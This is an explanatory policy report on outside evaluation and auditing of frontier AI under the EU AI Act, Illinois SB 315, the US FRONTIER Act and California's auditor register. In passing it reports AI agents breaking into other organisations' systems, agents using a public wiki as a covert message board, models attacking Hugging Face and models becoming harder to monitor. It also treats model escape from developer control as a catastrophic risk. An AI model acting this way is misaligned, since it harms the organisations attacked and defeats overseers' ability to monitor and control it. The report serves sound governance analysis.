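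| Model Report | The provider | Why is the remaining risk acceptable? | A justification, sent to the AI Office |
| Supervision | The AI Office | Has the provider met its duties? | No action, further questions, an order or a fine |

Only the last of these is a compliance assessment, and the evaluator need not give any opinion on the law.

Suppose an evaluator finds that, without its safeguards, a model can complete 28 of 40 simulated attacks on company networks. With the safeguards on, the model completes one. The provider reports both figures, sells the model only to vetted customers, monitors their use and explains why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider may have done everything the Act requires, even though the evaluator has found a serious danger.

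Another provider trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, but the training goes badly and the model can barely write working code. Although the model is harmless, the provider breaks the law by never notifying the AI Office, and again by giving a figure below the threshold when the Office asks about the training.

The Act itself treats the risks a model poses separately from its provider's compliance. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the provider has met its obligations if the information the Office requested is insufficient. The Office can investigate systemic risks without suspecting wrongdoing, and the Commission can then require a provider to reduce a risk even if the provider has broken no rule.

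The two questions are still hard to separate in practice, because signatories define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, objects that the Office has to enforce the law using definitions it has little control over. She argues that deciding what counts as safe, or when to stop testing, is a choice rather than a technical finding, and that providers do not have to disclose it as one. The last point is less true of signatories, who must explain to the AI Office how they decided to release a model and keep records of their key decisions. But the public has no right to those records, so the public taxonomy of such choices that Martino Lena proposes would still be useful.

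### The AI Office's own powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a large company, the maximum fine is the same as under the rules for high-risk systems. A misleading answer or a refusal of access can also lead to a fine (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

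Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission begins by issuing a decision that states what access it needs for an evaluation and by when. It can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it and any access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for the provider to prepare a model for the test. By comparison, Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access similar to an employee's, and evaluators whom a provider appoints under the Code get "adequate" access.

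The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with the provider under evaluation or any other in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert. These checks make sense, but applying them strictly would leave few candidates, because many of the most experienced evaluators regularly work with developers.

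In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, welcomed the broad access powers in its comments on a draft and recommended seven improvements.

The evaluation unit is small for such a task. Days before the powers took effect, it had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

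### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Cornelißen reports that they went to more than 30 providers, mainly those not yet in informal contact with the Office. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

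OpenAI and Anthropic were already in contact with the EU AI Office. After their agents broke into other organisations' systems over the summer, the Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent them information requests too. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Euronews report in which Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to the incidents, partly because it mainly regulates models on the EU market and some of the break-ins began during a developer's own tests.

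OpenAI filed an incident report about agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the duty to report without undue delay. In September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Its results may help the AI Office understand the danger they pose, but ENISA doesn't decide whether their developers have complied with the Act.

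On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model. Since then it has only asked more questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The same newsletter describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to be ready to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines. Four months is a short time for a regulator with new powers, and a badly prepared case could fail in court. But developers release models so quickly that the Office may finish investigating one only after its successor has replaced it.

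### Secure access

Developers often give security as a reason to limit outside access. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, tried to make that reason specific enough to check. The study, which received financial support from Google, draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts from developers, evaluators, governments and elsewhere. It covers only access by private evaluators and researchers, not regulators, to models whose weights are not public.

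RUSI's central finding is that no accepted framework links each kind of evaluation to the access it needs and the security risks that access creates. The Code requires adequate access but doesn't define "adequate". Developers worried about leaks therefore tend to give too little access, and evaluators have no norm to cite when they ask for more.

Hurel and colleagues list seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the work has ended. They give each risk an indicative severity for each of six types of access, which range from sending the model questions to using its internals, training data or the computers it runs on. For each risk they propose technical, procedural or contractual protections and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should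 provide them.

This makes a blanket refusal harder to defend. An evaluator who tests whether users can get past a model's safeguards may only need to send it questions, so the risk of weight theft is a poor reason to turn that evaluator away. If another evaluator needs access to the model's internals, the developer can let them work in a secure room instead of giving them a copy of the model. Stolen credentials are a real danger, as METR found when attackers took one of its access keys. But the ratings come from expert judgement, not counts of past incidents. The list also deals mainly with threats to the model, rather than attacks by the model like those in the UK institute's test of July 2026.

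### Exceptions and scarce evaluators

The Code's exceptions are open to the objection that the provider decides whether they apply. The provider runs the benchmarks that show a model to be similarly safe. It also writes the call for evaluators and sets their terms, so a company that offered little time, poor access or strict confidentiality could expect few applicants and then report that it had found nobody suitable. Signatories of the open letter described by Uuk similarly complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, including how much computing power a provider used and what its evaluations found.

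The argument for an exemption is that qualified evaluators are scarce. Hurel and colleagues describe the field as nascent and name only a handful of specialised organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. Without an exemption, a small company could have to hold back a fairly safe model for months because every evaluator was busy, and larger developers might hire unqualified evaluators just to satisfy the rule. Exempting models that are no more capable than an older one also leaves experts more time for models that might be more dangerous.

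A shortage of evaluators justifies an exception, but the provider shouldn't be left to judge whether its own search was good enough. The AI Office could publish the calls, keep a record of who applied and ask rejected evaluators what terms they had been offered. The Commission is already allowed to set up a standing list of experts for its own evaluations, and a similar list for providers would make it much harder for them to claim that they couldn't find an evaluator. The first exception needs a different check, because a model can score lower than its predecessor on every benchmark and still be more likely to deceive its users. The Code excludes such a model from the exception only if the provider knows about the difference, and an outside evaluator might have found it when the provider didn't.

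## The yearly audit of frontier developers in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the largest developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year to check how they behave. Under the EU's Code of Practice, outside evaluators test a developer's models instead. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028.

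The law does not fit the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between safety assessment and compliance assessment, because the auditor reports on compliance with a statute that mainly requires each developer to follow a safety framework it wrote itself.

### Who needs an audit

The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ calculations. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters exceeded the EU threshold but would reach only 12% of the Act's.

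The developer of such a model needs an audit only if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. This spares small companies the expense, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors and train one of the world's most capable models without needing an audit, because its revenue was still below the threshold.

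From 1 January 2028, each large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the Act calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company then applies, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risks from models the company uses internally.

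The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways. It might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might escape the control of its developer or user.

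California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, on which Illinois modelled much of its law, also require frameworks, transparency reports and reports of serious incidents, but neither requires a yearly outside audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the Illinois law the first in the US to require one. In California, a developer can say it has followed its framework without an auditor having to confirm it. Officials in California and New York will be able to read the Illinois audit reports, because developers must post them online.

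### Checking a company against its own promises

Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, examined independent reviews of whether companies follow their own safety frameworks a year before Illinois adopted the idea. They note that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company does so, and in a compliance review an independent party assesses this. They distinguish it from a review of whether the framework is adequate, and from a compliance audit, which typically concerns legal duties. The Illinois Act makes following one's own framework a legal duty, so its audit combines the compliance review with the legal audit.

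Companies that expect a review are more likely to do what they promised, and the review also gives assurance to people inside and outside the company. A board of directors, for example, may not know that staff skipped a test to meet a release date. Homewood and colleagues also list three drawbacks: the reviewer could leak secrets, the work costs money, and a bad finding could damage the company's reputation. They think practices from other industries can partly reduce these problems. They then set out six practical questions, each with options ranging from minimalist to comprehensive, and the Illinois law settles most of these questions.

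| Question | Answer in Illinois |
|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | A competent third party that the developer chooses and may pay. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result |
| What information can the reviewer use? | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published |
| How does the reviewer assess compliance? | By generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, with a finding on whether the developer has "substantially complied" |
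| What becomes public? | A summary and a redacted copy of the report, within 30 days of the developer receiving it |
| How do the findings affect development and release? | The auditor recommends improvements, but the developer does not have to delay or withdraw a model |
| When does the review take place? | Every year from 2028, or from 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, if that is later |

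The auditor's report must be much fuller than the summary of a New York bias audit. It must describe any material departure from the requirements and the reasons for it. It must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have enough authority. The auditor must explain the methods, disclose conflicts of interest and name everyone who took part, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

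To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. It may redact the published version where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

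The developer sends the same redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Both can request access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the Act. The attorney general could probably get the full report through an investigation or a lawsuit, but the audit clause gives no right to it, so the attorney general may have to decide whether to investigate without reading the most important passages.

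A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a thorough audit could cost $1 million or more. Skipping an audit for the first time might therefore cost a developer no more than paying for one, apart from damage to its reputation.

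### What counts as compliance

The Illinois General Assembly's earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), would have required the auditor to assess whether a developer had complied with its own safety protocol. The 2026 Act also requires the auditor to check that the framework covers all ten subjects and that the company reviews it every year and publishes the required reports on new models.

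But the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework's thresholds are set at the right level or its safeguards are strong enough. One of the ten subjects is how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model. The auditor can check whether that review took place, but the developer decides what is adequate. Similarly, the framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties for testing, but the developer could write only that it uses them where appropriate.

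The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor some room to examine the danger itself, because the ban is in the same section of the Act and so falls within the audit. If a developer has told the public that its model cannot help anyone make a weapon, and the auditor finds internal tests that suggest otherwise, the auditor could report a violation even if the company fully followed its framework. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that honestly relied on a poor test might well not be in violation.

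### A weak framework, perfectly followed

A hypothetical developer, Alder, has a framework that requires extra safeguards against biological weapons once a model correctly answers 95% of a set of 200 virology questions. Staff must run the test once before release, and a vice-president must sign the result. The model gets 176 questions right, or 88%. The vice-president signs, and Alder releases the model without extra safeguards. The auditor finds the threshold in the framework, the test in the logs and the signature on the form, and reports that Alder has substantially complied.

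Now suppose the answer key is wrong for 16 of the 200 questions. A model that knew every answer would score only 184, or 92%. No model could reach the threshold without repeating some of the key's mistakes, so Alder has promised safeguards that it will probably never have to add. An auditor might notice and mention this, but Alder has not departed from its framework.

Birch sets its threshold at 50%, gives the model ten attempts at each question and tests a version without safeguards. It also requires an outside laboratory to check any new safeguards before release. The model crosses the threshold, so Birch adds safeguards. The laboratory confirms that they work, but its report arrives four days after the release, so Birch has broken its framework. If the auditor considers the breach material, the audit report must describe it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million. A reader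 who compared the two published summaries would think Alder was the safer company.

The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. Birch's lawyers might advise it to replace "before release" with "in a timely manner". If the change is material, Birch must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so outsiders could at least see that it had weakened its policy.

There is still a good argument for auditing only compliance. The frameworks are public, so a biologist can criticise a 95% threshold without an auditor's help, but cannot find out whether the company ran the test. It also makes sense for the few qualified auditors to spend their time on what nobody else can see. The argument is weaker when judging the framework also requires hidden information. If Alder keeps its virology questions private, as it probably should, nobody outside the company will learn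 that the answer key is wrong.

### How certain the auditor can be

An auditor's conclusion that a company followed its framework may be close to certain, or it may do little more than repeat what the company said. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how certain a conclusion is. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost and readiness |
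|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a system, through ordinary queries and with some safeguards on or off; a little internal information; key staff | Most of the company's statements, and that practice matches the documents | $300,000–$600,000; already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training and test logs; records of computing power, release decisions and incidents; staff from across the company | That the unsampled parts resemble the samples, and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
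| AAL-3, high | The internals of every model, all training data and any decision, with continuous monitoring over several years | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, the computing hardware and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

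A first-level auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A second-level auditor might report that they reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. The second conclusion is much closer to what a compliance audit needs. A first-level auditor can spot an obvious gap between a company's policy and its documents, but will probably miss a gap between the documents and what staff did.

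METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report counts as AAL-1 because it took weeks rather than years, covered particular models and relied heavily on the company's statements.

AAL-3 is difficult because the auditor must rule out a large hidden training run. This requires a full account of what the company's chips have been doing, backed by cryptographic records that nobody can alter undetected. The auditor also needs access to almost everything without becoming a way for secrets to leak. OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software, has tested a possible solution with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. It uses secure areas of a chip to protect both the model and the evaluator's test. As of January 2026, they had tested it only on small systems not in real use.

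At AAL-4, the checks must work even against a well-funded company determined to cheat. Auditors would verify the hardware itself and even destroy some chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to verify an agreement on AI. In January 2026, they called AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 at least very difficult. The 2027 dates depended on significant investment beginning soon.

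### Which level the Illinois law could reach

The Act does not specify a level of assurance. The right to all reasonably necessary materials should give the auditor most of the documents needed for AAL-2, such as test logs, release decisions and the unredacted framework. But "materials" does not clearly cover interviews with staff or use of the model, and an AAL-2 auditor needs both. An auditor who cannot rerun a test can only confirm that the company logged it. The auditor could argue that interviews and tests are also reasonably necessary, but the Act has no procedure for settling that dispute.

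The Act's independence rules are also weaker than AAL-2 requires. They set no waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, and no limit on how far an auditor may depend on one client. AAL-3 goes beyond the Act because it involves years of continuous monitoring and payment from somebody other than the company, while the Act requires one audit a year and lets the developer pay.

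A determined auditor with a cooperative client could probably reach AAL-2, but an audit that does little more than review documents and tests no models might also satisfy the law. Since the report must describe the methods and the information reviewed, experts should be able to tell which kind of audit took place. Requiring auditors to state the level would make this clear to other readers.

However, a higher assurance level would not have exposed Alder's weakness. An AAL-4 audit confined to compliance would establish almost beyond doubt that Alder had followed its threshold, but would not reveal that the threshold was useless. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to compare companies with industry best practice as well.

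### Harms outside the frameworks

An auditor who checks a framework will also miss any risks the law and the company left out of it. Brundage and colleagues compared how far company policies, state laws and the EU's Code of Practice cover four kinds of risk.

| Kind of risk | Company policies | California and New York laws | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse, such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud | Partly | Partly | Fully |
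| Unintended behaviour, such as permanently deleting critical files | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Information security, such as theft of a model or of users' data | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Social effects, such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm | Partly | Not at all | Partly |

The Illinois law came later, but its definitions put it close to the California and New York laws. A chatbot that encouraged a hundred users to harm themselves, one at a time over a year, would not pose a catastrophic risk under the Act, because any resulting deaths would not come from a single incident. Illinois probably deserves a rating below "fully" for information security, since the framework has to cover the theft of unreleased model weights but not the theft of users' data.

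Surprisingly, the Act counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The framework would not have to cover a criminal who directed a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, even though that attack could cause the same damage as one the model carried out alone.

Brundage and colleagues tested their categories against the 300 most recent reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. The categories covered every case except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car accidents, and those where the harm was not very significant. This is good evidence that the categories include most of what has gone wrong so far. It is weaker evidence about slow changes that nobody would report as an incident, such as people losing skills by relying on AI, which Brundage and colleagues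 deliberately left out.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would add the judgement of adequacy that Illinois left out. It has two levels of outside assessment. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the bill with Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that an earlier draft built on the audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315 and was published soon after the state legislature passed that law.

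The bill would require a yearly audit of whether a developer complies with its own framework, if the developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Much of this is copied from Illinois, but the bill explicitly gives auditors access to staff and systems as well as materials. It would also cover some start-ups that Illinois does not, because its revenue threshold is much lower and it counts spending too.

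A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are adequate. It would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the company could not prepare its own version first. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use.

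If Alder were large enough, its compliance auditor would still pass it, but an IVO that found the mistakes in the answer key should not. The bill also makes the government set minimum requirements for frameworks, which might rule out such a threshold.

The standard the IVO would have to apply is a difficulty. It treats safeguards as adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose a model should bring benefits worth $200 billion and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 5%, an expected loss of $50 billion, but fails if the chance is 25%, an expected loss of $250 billion. Two competent assessors could easily disagree by that much, because they have no record of similar catastrophes to learn from. Many people would also object to a test that accepts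 a 5% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, particularly if they would suffer the disaster and others would get most of the benefits.

OpenAI supports parts of the bill. On 10 September, Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) reported that the company wanted national rules that included independent assessment and evaluation before release. Five days later, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had endorsed the audit proposal. OpenAI had previously backed state laws, but never a federal requirement for third-party assessment.

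The company may well believe that outside assessment makes AI safer, but it would also gain from one set of rules. The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office cites the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples. People who distrust federal enforcement could reasonably prefer to keep the Illinois audit, even though the federal assessment would be more demanding on paper. Illinois has already provided for a less drastic arrangement, in which its emergency management agency can let developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal rule.

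The bill is a long way from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its introduction and referral to two House committees on 23 July, and nothing since. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, was pushing for a committee to revise it in September. He also wanted new rules on containing models, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described efforts to pass binding safeguards as stalled. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

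### Yearly audits and fast-moving companies

Critics can fairly object that a yearly audit is too slow for this industry. Suppose an auditor examines all of 2028 and finishes three months after the year ends. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report. If staff skipped a test in January 2028, the public might not find out until the end of April 2029, by which time the company would probably have replaced the model more than once.

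Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because a company might connect the model to a new tool or relax a filter after the audit. They propose that auditors review things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would prompt a separate review, and software would continuously monitor for changes in how a system behaves. Each conclusion would also state the conditions under which it stops being valid.

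Illinois requires only the yearly audit. This is less of a weakness in a compliance audit than in a safety test, because an auditor can still establish in March whether staff followed the release procedure the previous June. The finding comes too late to stop that release, but it can improve the next one. The Illinois Act also requires developers to report the most serious incidents within 72 hours and, normally, to send the state every three months a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. The FRONTIER Act deals with the problem more directly, since an IVO would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

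The more serious objection is that the audit could become a box-ticking exercise. In New York, researchers found no published audit in which the auditor had failed a hiring tool, and a frontier developer can likewise choose an auditor it expects to be lenient. The Illinois auditor need only have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, so a large accounting firm could qualify by hiring a few consultants. Organisations with more expertise might breach the ban on financial interests, a term the Act does not define. For example, METR's free use of developers' models might count as a financial interest.

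*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they approve a company's accounts. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which approved the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. But the risk to Arthur Andersen's reputation did not prevent the fraud, and a catastrophe involving AI could do far more harm before anyone learned that the auditor had been careless. An auditor's reputation also depends on readers being able to tell a good audit from a bad one, which is harder when the developer has redacted the report.

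Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors and creating a body to supervise them, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Illinois has neither, although California has begun to set up a register. An auditor in Illinois risks losing a client by being strict and faces no penalty under the state's Act for being lenient. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs a stronger reason to be strict, because an IVO could lose its licence for approving inadequate safeguards unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy.

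Even a fairly mechanical audit would have some value. Staff are less likely to skip a test if they know an auditor will compare the release records with the framework, and a company that has to sign off on its procedures every year may discover that nobody was responsible for one of them. The Illinois emergency management agency must report to the legislature by 1 January 2029 and can recommend changes to the Act, but by then it will have seen at most one round of audits.

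## California's register of AI auditors

Illinois requires the largest developers to have a yearly audit but sets few requirements for the auditors. California has started by regulating the auditors, and its AB 1405 requires people who do certain AI audits to register with the state. A companion law, SB 813, has a state agency decide what qualifies an auditor to judge the risks of AI. Legislators had to define an AI audit to write these laws.

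AB 1405 and SB 813 both became law on 9 September 2026, as Chapters 178 and 179 of that year's statutes. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduce the final texts. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office, and the agency then has until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria. The register must open by 1 January 2029, and from that day unregistered people may not do the audits it covers.

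Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires any company to have an audit, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. SB 813 explicitly rules out such a requirement, and AB 1405 places duties on auditors, not on the companies they examine. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its July analysis, *SB 813* (2026), that legislators had proposed several audit requirements but California had not yet enacted one.

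### What counts as an audit

AB 1405 defines an AI auditor as anyone who "assesses an AI system or model on behalf of a third party". Elsewhere in the field, "third party" means the auditor. The bill's phrase is probably meant to exclude companies that check their own systems. Read literally, it could also exclude a firm that a developer hires to audit the developer's model, since the developer is the first party. That reading would leave the law with almost nothing to regulate, so a court is unlikely to accept it.

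Auditors must register only if they conduct a "covered AI audit". Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has put in place for an AI system or model and that are "necessary for compliance with state law". The Transparency Coalition omits this limit when it describes the law as barring unregistered people from conducting an AI audit.

State law has to make the controls necessary but doesn't have to require the audit, which is a significant change from earlier versions. *AB 1405* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025) described a bill about audits carried out under state statutes, and BABL AI, an audit firm that supported the bill, took it to cover audits that state law mandates. Since California mandated none, a register limited to them might have opened with nobody obliged to join.

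The final definition already applies to some voluntary work. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer hires an outsider in 2029 to check whether its staff follow the framework, that outsider must be on the register, even though the developer did not have to hire anyone.

An auditor who checks compliance with a developer's framework for Illinois may also need to register in California, because the developer will probably use much the same framework in both states. AB 1405 does not affect audits required by "any other statute" that comes into operation before its own provisions do. The text does not make clear whether that phrase includes the statutes of other states, but if it does, the Illinois audit may be exempt.

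### Four assessors

Applying the definition to four kinds of assessor gives only one easy answer.

| Assessor | Is the work a covered audit? | What the text leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that audits hiring tools for bias | Not when it audits for New York's law. In California, probably yes if it examines an employer's safeguards against discrimination | Whether calculating an impact ratio, and nothing else, assesses a control |
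| A certifier of management systems | Usually not, because it checks the company against a standard | Whether the answer changes when state law requires the same procedure |
| A benchmark publisher | No | Very little |
| A research group testing a frontier model before release | Not if it only measures what the model can do. Yes if it checks whether the developer follows its safety framework | Whether a test of the model's safeguards is covered |

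A benchmark publisher such as Artificial Analysis examines a model's answers and does not need to look at the developer's procedures. The law would not cover it even if a developer asked it to test a model early, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

Whether a bias auditor is assessing internal controls depends on how much of the employer's conduct it examines. California prohibits discrimination in hiring, so an employer needs some way of preventing it. The auditor is assessing internal controls if it reviews how the employer chose its software, who can overrule a score and what happens after a complaint. If it only calculates a ratio, such as 0.79, from a spreadsheet, it is measuring a result. The employer might call that measurement one of its controls, but the auditor would then be carrying out the control rather than assessing it.

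It is harder to tell whether certifiers must register, because they examine internal controls. For example, a certifier working to ISO/IEC 42001 might sample a frontier developer's risk assessments to check whether the company meets the standard. The rules for certifying bodies distinguish this from a legal compliance audit, but the developer may need the same risk assessments to comply with SB 53. The certifier would have to register if the test is the nature of the control, but not if it is the purpose of the audit.

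The research group's answer could change during a single project. When it measures how often a model completes a cyberattack, it is assessing the model. If it then tries to get past the filter that blocks such attacks, it is testing whether a safeguard works, and a filter is arguably one of the "systems" the company has put in place for the model. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, as Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* explains. That duty brings evaluators' work closer to what state law requires, though it doesn't make every evaluator an auditor.

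Groups that work for free must also register, because the ban on unregistered auditors covers anyone who conducts a covered audit, as well as anyone who offers or sells one. METR, which took no payment from Anthropic, would have to register just as a commercial firm would if it did covered work. A registered auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the attorney general, but AB 1405 sets no specific penalty for an auditor that never registered.

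The Government Operations Agency, which will run the register, can clear up much of this by regulation before 2029. Until it does, cautious certifiers and research groups will probably plan to register, while others may call their work "evaluation" instead.

### What registered auditors must do

An auditor registers by giving the agency its business details, the California laws it audits under, any certifications it holds and a description of its services in no more than 500 words. It must also submit its standard operating procedure, including the standards it uses and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. It may redact trade secrets. AB 1405 sets no examination or minimum experience, so registration does not yet amount to a licence. An audit team must collectively have the necessary skills, but the auditor judges this itself when it assigns the team.

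The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must display their registration number on advertisements for covered audits, but the advertisements don't have to repeat the disclaimer. A customer who sees an official number beside the word "auditor" could easily assume that California has checked the firm's competence.

The independence rules bar an auditor from auditing its own work or having an interest in the client that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. Nobody on the team may have had a major part in the work under audit as an employee of the client during the previous 12 months, and team members may not look for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the client for a year afterwards, but the final law dropped this. Auditors can therefore apply for a job with the client as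 soon as the audit ends, and those who hope to do so may be tempted to avoid annoying the client.

At the end of the audit, the auditor gives the client a signed report. It must set out the scope, the results and the supporting evidence, suggest remedies where appropriate, and describe whether the company followed its own safety rules, so far as they fall within the scope. It must also list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. In its work on Anthropic, METR negotiated the right to make such gaps public. AB 1405 will require registered auditors to report them to the client, but not to anyone else. The law also gives auditors no right of access to a company's records, models or staff, so an auditor who is refused access can only record the refusal or withdraw from the audit.

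Licensed accountants must also register, but they count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their profession's existing standards. They count as meeting the reporting rules too if their report also covers the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures. This arrangement is understandable because accountants already have a licence, a code of conduct and a body that can discipline them. However, a board created to supervise accountants may have to decide whether one of them examined a model's safeguards competently.

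### Independent verification organisations

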